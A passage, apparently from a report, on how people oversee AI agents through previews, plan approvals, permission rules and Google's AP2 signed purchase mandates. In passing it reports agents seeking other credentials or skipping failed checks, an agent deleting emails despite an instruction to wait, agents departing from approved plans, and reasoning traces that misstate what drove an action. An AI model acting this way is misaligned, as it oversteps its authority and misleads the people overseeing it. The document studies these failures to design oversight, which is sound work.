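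The evidence for the final improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, is weak. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate a drop of 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. They added the user's own instruction and the log together, so nobody can tell how much quoting people's words back to them helps. The volunteers had also come specifically to judge requests, half of which were bad. Someone who meets one bad request in a hundred, in the middle of other work, will probably be less alert.

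The remaining difference is that people can often change a plan, while a prompt usually offers only yes or no. In the most direct test of this, by He and colleagues, being able to edit a plan did not make people better at judging it. Wu and colleagues' survey gives some reason for hope. Developers who inspected *diffs*, displays that mark exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. However, this may only be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

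Plans also have a weakness, because they leave things out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. For example, most people would approve "Cancel the meetings on the chosen Friday" even if the assistant had chosen the wrong Friday.

### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling permissions in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, with tasks such as email and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages,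 went beyond them.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model lets some actions through and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person writes rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not make people better at catching overreach. In the second design, which was close to the ideal of asking only when in doubt, the model let through eight necessary actions and referred all seven overreaching ones to people, so 70% of the prompts they saw should have been refused. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they had to decide on every action.

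The rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Some people may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, but Yan did not test that explanation.

The study is a weak test of fatigue, because 18 prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few for attention to decline much. People might also have approved some of these actions because they liked them. Someone who agreed to $12 of travel insurance that the original task never mentioned may have noticed it and wanted it. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended.

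These results could reduce the savings in the earlier example of 100 requests, where showing previews for only the ten doubtful ones saved 142 minutes, assuming people caught 60% of the misreadings in them. If rare previews raise that rate only to the 17% that Anthropic found early in sessions, showing the ten saves about 38 minutes. If the rate stays at 13.6%, showing the ten saves about 30 minutes, which is still twice as much as showing all 100.

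There is still a case for showing fewer previews, but most of the benefit comes from the system picking the right requests to preview, and much less from people reading more carefully. A comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), provides some support for this. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected people's ability to correct those actions.

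### Highlighting the assumptions

Another remedy is to shorten the preview to what the person might disagree with. For the calendar request, it could leave out "cancel 5 meetings" and show only "Assuming you mean the 9th, and every future occurrence".

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) worked towards a display like this in three studies of 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent, and began with its existing record of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

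For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of what the agent did, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people with the list judged it correctly 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the linked text and 39% for the flowchart.

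The flowchart seems to have done badly because it made the agent's method look sensible. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process was reasonable or that they would have done it similarly. Participants in the study by He and colleagues may have trusted faulty plans for the same reason.

The list looked promising, but people did different tasks with each summary and took longest with the list. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and a system might miss assumptions that they caught.

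In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the old one. People found errors faster with the new interface, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface. The researchers worry about that last result with good reason. Someone who has gone through a list of assumptions may feel that they have checked everything, including whatever the list left out.

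The studies had few participants, and in at least the first two they all came from one large technology company, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. People were also checking finished answers, and might treat a preview differently. But the studies don't support the hope that a shorter, better-aimed display will make people catch more mistakes. Such displays did save people time, which still helps somewhat under the expected-cost rule because it lowers v.

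Highlighting only what has changed is a related idea with even less evidence. Several participants in the first study asked to see how a revised plan differed from the previous one. This would help someone who corrects the date in a calendar preview and wants to know whether anything else changed, but not someone seeing the first preview of a request, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

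### Making people think before they approve

Some researchers try to require people's attention instead of attracting it. They use a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think about an AI system's suggestion before they can go on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such steps did more than explanations to reduce overreliance, the tendency to accept wrong suggestions. People found the most effective steps the most annoying.

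*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to plans. In the experiment, 214 people did five writing tasks with an AI tool. For each task, the tool produced a six-step plan (four steps for the warm-up) and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

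Each person rated how ready the work was, did their group's task, and then rated the work again. People in one group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI tool must have assumed about the project. Those in another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel harder. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

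This is the best evidence so far that a remedy can make people more critical of a plan. The main difference from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display is that people had to work out an assumption or choose one from a list, which is harder to skim than a list they only read. But everyone saw the plan together with the finished draft, so the experiment did not strictly test a preview. It also lasted only about an hour, and people could start clicking through the exercise without thinking after hundreds of tasks.

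A stricter version would have people say what they expect before they see what the system intends to do. Ghosh and colleagues did not try this, since their participants read the plan and draft first. In the calendar case, the assistant might ask "Which date should I clear?" and show its own choice only after the person answered. But that would be a clarifying question, and the assistant might as well use the answer.

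Asking people to say what they expect before they see the system's interpretation has its own risk, because someone who states the wrong expectation would then reject a correct interpretation. In Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment, people did worse when they had to supply a test's result than when they judged a proposed one.

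## Does the system do what it showed?

Someone who reads a preview carefully still depends on the system to do what it showed. A *faithful preview* matches what the system then does, even if the system has misread the request. Suppose a person wants the 16th cleared. If the assistant shows "Friday 9 October" and then clears the 9th, the preview is faithful, and the person has a chance to object. If it shows the 16th but clears the 9th, the person will approve the wrong action however carefully they read the preview.

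### Where the display comes from

How far people can rely on a preview depends on how the system produces it. This table orders previews by how closely the display is linked to the action, from closest to loosest.

| What the person sees | In the calendar case |
|---|---|
| The object that the system will execute | The form whose entries go to the calendar when the person presses the button |
| A description that fixed rules compute from what will run | "Delete all events on 9 October 2026 and their future occurrences" |
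| A model's summary of what will run | "I'll clear your Friday and let everyone know" |
| A model's restatement of the request, written without consulting what will run | "You'd like me to cancel your meetings next Friday" |

When the system executes the displayed object, what it runs must match what it showed, but the object may not show all the consequences of running it. For example, a calendar service might release the meeting room whenever an event is removed, and the form has no field for that. An extreme case is an approval prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` and not what the script does.

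Fixed rules describe the same operation the same way every time, so a designer can test them. They mislead people when they skip something or use the same words for two different operations. Liu and colleagues faced the second problem when they translated Python back into English. Square brackets in Python can select a column of a table or the first character of a piece of text. Rules based only on the code's syntax would describe both the same way, so their software first determines what kind of data each expression refers to. The software covers only part of Python, a common limitation of this approach.

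A model can summarise any code or tool call, but the summary may leave out what matters. For example, "I'll clear your Friday and let everyone know" could be a true description of a call that deletes every future team meeting. If the model also sees the original request, it may describe what the person asked for instead of what the call does, so it is probably safer to give it only the call. A summary can also misdescribe a correct call, and the person may then change an action that was already right.

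A system that writes its restatement without consulting the action interprets the request twice, once to restate it and once to act on it. Suppose each interpretation is right 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, people would see a correct restatement before 95% of the wrong actions. In practice the figure would be lower, because a model will often make the same mistake twice, but a correct restatement is still weak evidence that the action will be correct.

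Some models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning has a similar weakness when it is used to show people how the model has understood them, because it can omit what determined the action or include reasons that played no part in it.

### Restatements that echo the request

Suppose an assistant misreads 50 requests. In 30 of them, its restatement reveals the misreading. In the other 20, the restatement only repeats the person's own words, so it looks right even though the assistant has misunderstood. Someone who checks every restatement perfectly can therefore catch only 30 of the mistakes, and someone who notices 60% of the visible ones catches 18 and misses 32. These numbers are invented, but in any system, a restatement that only repeats the request can't reveal a misreading.

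In the expected-cost rule, the catch rate is therefore a product:

d = s × r

where s is the share of misreadings that the preview reveals and r is the share of those that the person notices. Getting people to pay more attention raises only r.

In this example s is 0.6, which can be low enough that a preview isn't worth showing. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, each mistake wastes an hour, and people notice 13.6% of the mistakes they are shown. A preview that revealed every misreading would save about 24 seconds per request and take 15 seconds to read. With s at 0.6, it would save just under 15 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to read.

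"You'd like me to cancel your meetings next Friday" fits all sixteen readings of the calendar request. To clarify "next Friday", a restatement has to give the date, as in "Friday 9 October, the day after tomorrow", where the last phrase helps people who don't know today's date. Even this version leaves eight readings possible.

Designers can test for echoes without users by changing one setting in the tool call, such as the date or the series, and checking whether the restatement changes too. If it doesn't, no reader could tell the two actions apart. The test works only if the system generates the restatement from the call, which is another reason to generate it that way.

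The assistant may also read a request correctly but then do something other than what it showed. The person can't catch this by checking the preview, because they have no reason to reject it. If this happens in 2% of the 950 requests the assistant read correctly, it adds 19 wrong actions.

### Approvals that go out of date

A preview can be accurate when the person approves it and wrong by the time the system acts.

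One cause is that the agent changes its plan. It may show a plan to cancel five meetings and then find that it can't cancel two of them because other people organised them. It might decline those two, or email the organisers to ask them to cancel. Either could be sensible, but the person hasn't approved either one. The agents in Anthropic's log that looked for other credentials, or skipped a failed check, had also met an obstacle partway through a task.

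The calendar can also change before the person approves. Suppose the person has corrected the date. At 9:00 the assistant shows five meetings on 16 October, and at 9:20 the person approves cancelling them. In between, a colleague has added a job interview to that day. If the approval covers "all meetings on 16 October", the assistant cancels the interview. If it covers only the five meetings shown, the interview stays and the day isn't free. Neither rule is always right, so the assistant could instead compare the calendar with the version it showed and ask again only if something relevant has changed. Programmers call a change between checking and acting a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, and it has more chances to occur the longer an agent works alone.

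Finally, the approval can drop out of the text the model works from, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did before her agent deleted her emails. A plan that exists only in the conversation can be lost the same way. When the software condenses a long conversation, it might shorten "cancel these five meetings but keep the interview" to "clear the 16th".

### Plans that did not control the outcome

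The plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues shows that an agent can depart from a plan even when nothing has changed. The faulty currency plan mentioned both transactions, but the agent carried out only one. The people who trusted this plan were in a sense right about its contents, but they wrongly assumed that the agent would carry out all of it.

The trip plan failed for a different reason. It left the choice of itinerary to the agent, so it couldn't prevent a wrong choice, and the agent usually made one.

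The experiment's agent ran on an old model, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often current agents depart from their plans. They also combine departures from a plan with plans that were too vague to depart from. To separate the two cases, researchers can compare the agent's logged actions with the approved steps, and count the actions not covered by any step and the steps the agent didn't carry out. Testing how accurately a model describes its own next action requires a separate comparison, between a description recorded beforehand and the tool call that follows.

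### Tying the action to the approval

The most direct safeguard is to execute only what the person approved, as the calendar form does. A system loses this protection if, after a person approves a restatement, it passes the approved words back to a model that has to interpret them again.

In Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet system, sending a restatement back unchanged gave a different result about 15% of the time, even though they had set the model to vary its output as little as possible. A system that asked for approval of the restatement and then generated a new program from it could therefore do something other than what it had described after about one approval in seven. Keeping the first program and running it after approval avoids this problem.

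In a long task, nobody can approve every action in advance, because some depend on what the agent finds along the way. Software can instead compare each action with the approved plan, allow those the plan covers, and ask the person about the rest. This works only if the plan is specific enough for software to make the comparison. "Delete these five events" is specific enough, but "Cancel the meetings I organise and decline the rest" requires someone to work out which meetings belong to which group. If a model decides whether an action fits the plan, the check itself depends on another interpretation of the plan.

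A strict comparison would also produce many prompts, and people might stop reading them. It seems reasonable for the system to proceed without asking again if it would do less than the person approved, as when the organiser has already cancelled one of the five meetings. It should ask again before taking an action that affects another date, another person or a larger sum of money.

A third safeguard is a signed record of what the user approved, which lets someone other than the agent check whether an action matches it. This is most useful when the action involves several organisations that have no reason to trust the agent, as in a purchase.

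### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases that AI agents make on people's behalf. In 2026, Google released version 0.2, which adds payments an agent makes while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and a scheme from Mastercard as starting points for its own standards.

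AP2 records approvals in *mandates*, signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires roughly this sequence:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent passes the details to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on conventional software with no language model in it.
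3. The screen displays the details. If the user approves, they receive two signatures, one on a mandate for the shop and one on a mandate for the companies that handle the payment.
4. The shop checks the mandate against its own record and completes the sale only if they match.

The last step uses a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a document and that changes whenever the document does. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop must compare the hash in the mandate with that of its latest checkout. If the price rises or the agent adds an item after the user approves, the hashes no longer match and the sale should fail. This protects the user against an outdated approval without requiring the shop to trust the agent. The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating agents with hidden instructions, so it treats every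 agent as a possible attacker.

### Approving a purchase in advance

A user can't approve the final cart if they will be away when the agent makes the purchase, such as when they ask it to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. In that case, AP2 has the user approve an "open" mandate beforehand, which contains conditions instead of a particular checkout. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate itself, and the shop checks that the purchase meets every condition.

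In one example in AP2's documentation, the conditions allow one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. The shop can accept the red shoes with the socks but must refuse a cart with both pairs of shoes, or with no socks. Other conditions can limit the price, the shop, the payment date or the number of purchases. If the shop's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as unmet. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the cart directly.

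AP2 recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task requires. One sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour. The agent must not try a second purchase under the same mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first, which should prevent it from buying the shoes twice.

Shops have some discretion over when to ask the user again. An earlier version of AP2 describes someone who wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. If three kinds of seat fit, the shop can either ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest. Under the specification, shops are expected to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers, so the shop has its own interest in completing the sale when it decides whether to ask.

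### What the mandate records

AP2 ties the purchase firmly to the user's approval but does much less to tie that approval to what the user meant. The specification says how the agent works out the user's task is "outside of the scope of this specification".

AP2's two versions record the agent's understanding differently. In the earlier one, the mandate for when the user is absent could include a "Prompt Playback", which AP2 defined as the agent's understanding of the prompt in natural language. The user signed it, and the agent shared it with the shop. But in a sample mandate from that version, the description, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", reads like the user's own request rather than the agent's restatement of it. The fields for particular shops and products are empty, and the sample doesn't require the user to confirm the cart.

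That description seems to repeat the user's own words. It doesn't specify the size or which shoes count as cool, so signing it would leave both undecided. It is only sample data, and a careful developer could write something more specific, but the format would allow a description like this one.

Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before the user leaves, but the mandate formats in AP2's documentation have no field for that statement. They record products, quantities, shops, amounts and dates. This improves enforcement, because a shop's software can check a product number but not a word like "cool". However, the signed record no longer shows how the agent got from the request to the product. If the agent repeats back "red shoes" but lists both red and blue shoes in the mandate, the blue ones pass every check, and nothing in the mandate shows that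 red was required.

Even a list of products can hide a detail. In the documentation's sample, the open mandate allows one pair of shoes titled "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size, a women's 9, appears only in the product's identification code. Shops match products by this code, but people will read the title, so if the screen shows only titles, someone who takes a size 10 could approve the mandate without seeing that the size is wrong. The title does include the size at the final checkout, but the user may be away by then. Showing "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's 9" from the start would avoid this.

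In another example, the agent's request contains the mandates for the user to sign and a separate table for the confirmation screen, which lists one Adult Holland Lop Rabbit for $150. The example is only illustrative, and AP2 makes the Trusted Surface responsible for showing the contents of the mandates. But software that displayed the table without checking it against the mandates could show people one purchase and have them sign another. Building the table from the mandates by fixed rules would be safer.

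### What a signature proves

Signed mandates only partly address the worry that an agent might misinterpret a request or invent product details, although AP2's documentation presents them as the answer to it. In Proskauer's example, an agent bought 101 two-packs of dog food instead of two boxes. A user who sees the final cart could notice the mistake from the quantity or the total. But if the agent writes the same misreading into an open mandate and the user approves it without reading closely, the shop will find that the mandate allows 101 two-packs. A price limit could stop the sale if the user or the agent set a sensible one.

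A signature can also count against the user. The earlier version of AP2 includes a table of possible disputes. In one, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart, so the key evidence is the signed mandate showing the blue shoes. In another, the agent buys something outside the conditions the user signed, and the evidence is the mismatch between the purchase and those conditions. The table is a guide, and each payment network sets its own rules on who pays. Still, it shows how users who habitually approve purchases without vetting them, as Proskauer warned, could lose a dispute.

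The signature may not be the user's own, either. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the user consents on the company's screen. The company must prevent the agent from accessing that key. A shop that accepts a mandate signed this way relies on the company's word that somebody saw the details and agreed.

The documentation suggests that the same authorisation method could apply beyond payments. A calendar service could require a signed mandate that names five events on 16 October and expires in ten minutes. It would then refuse to delete anything on the 9th, even if the agent had since changed its plan. But if the agent had misread "next Friday" and the person had signed a mandate for the 9th, the service would verify the signature, match the five events and delete them.
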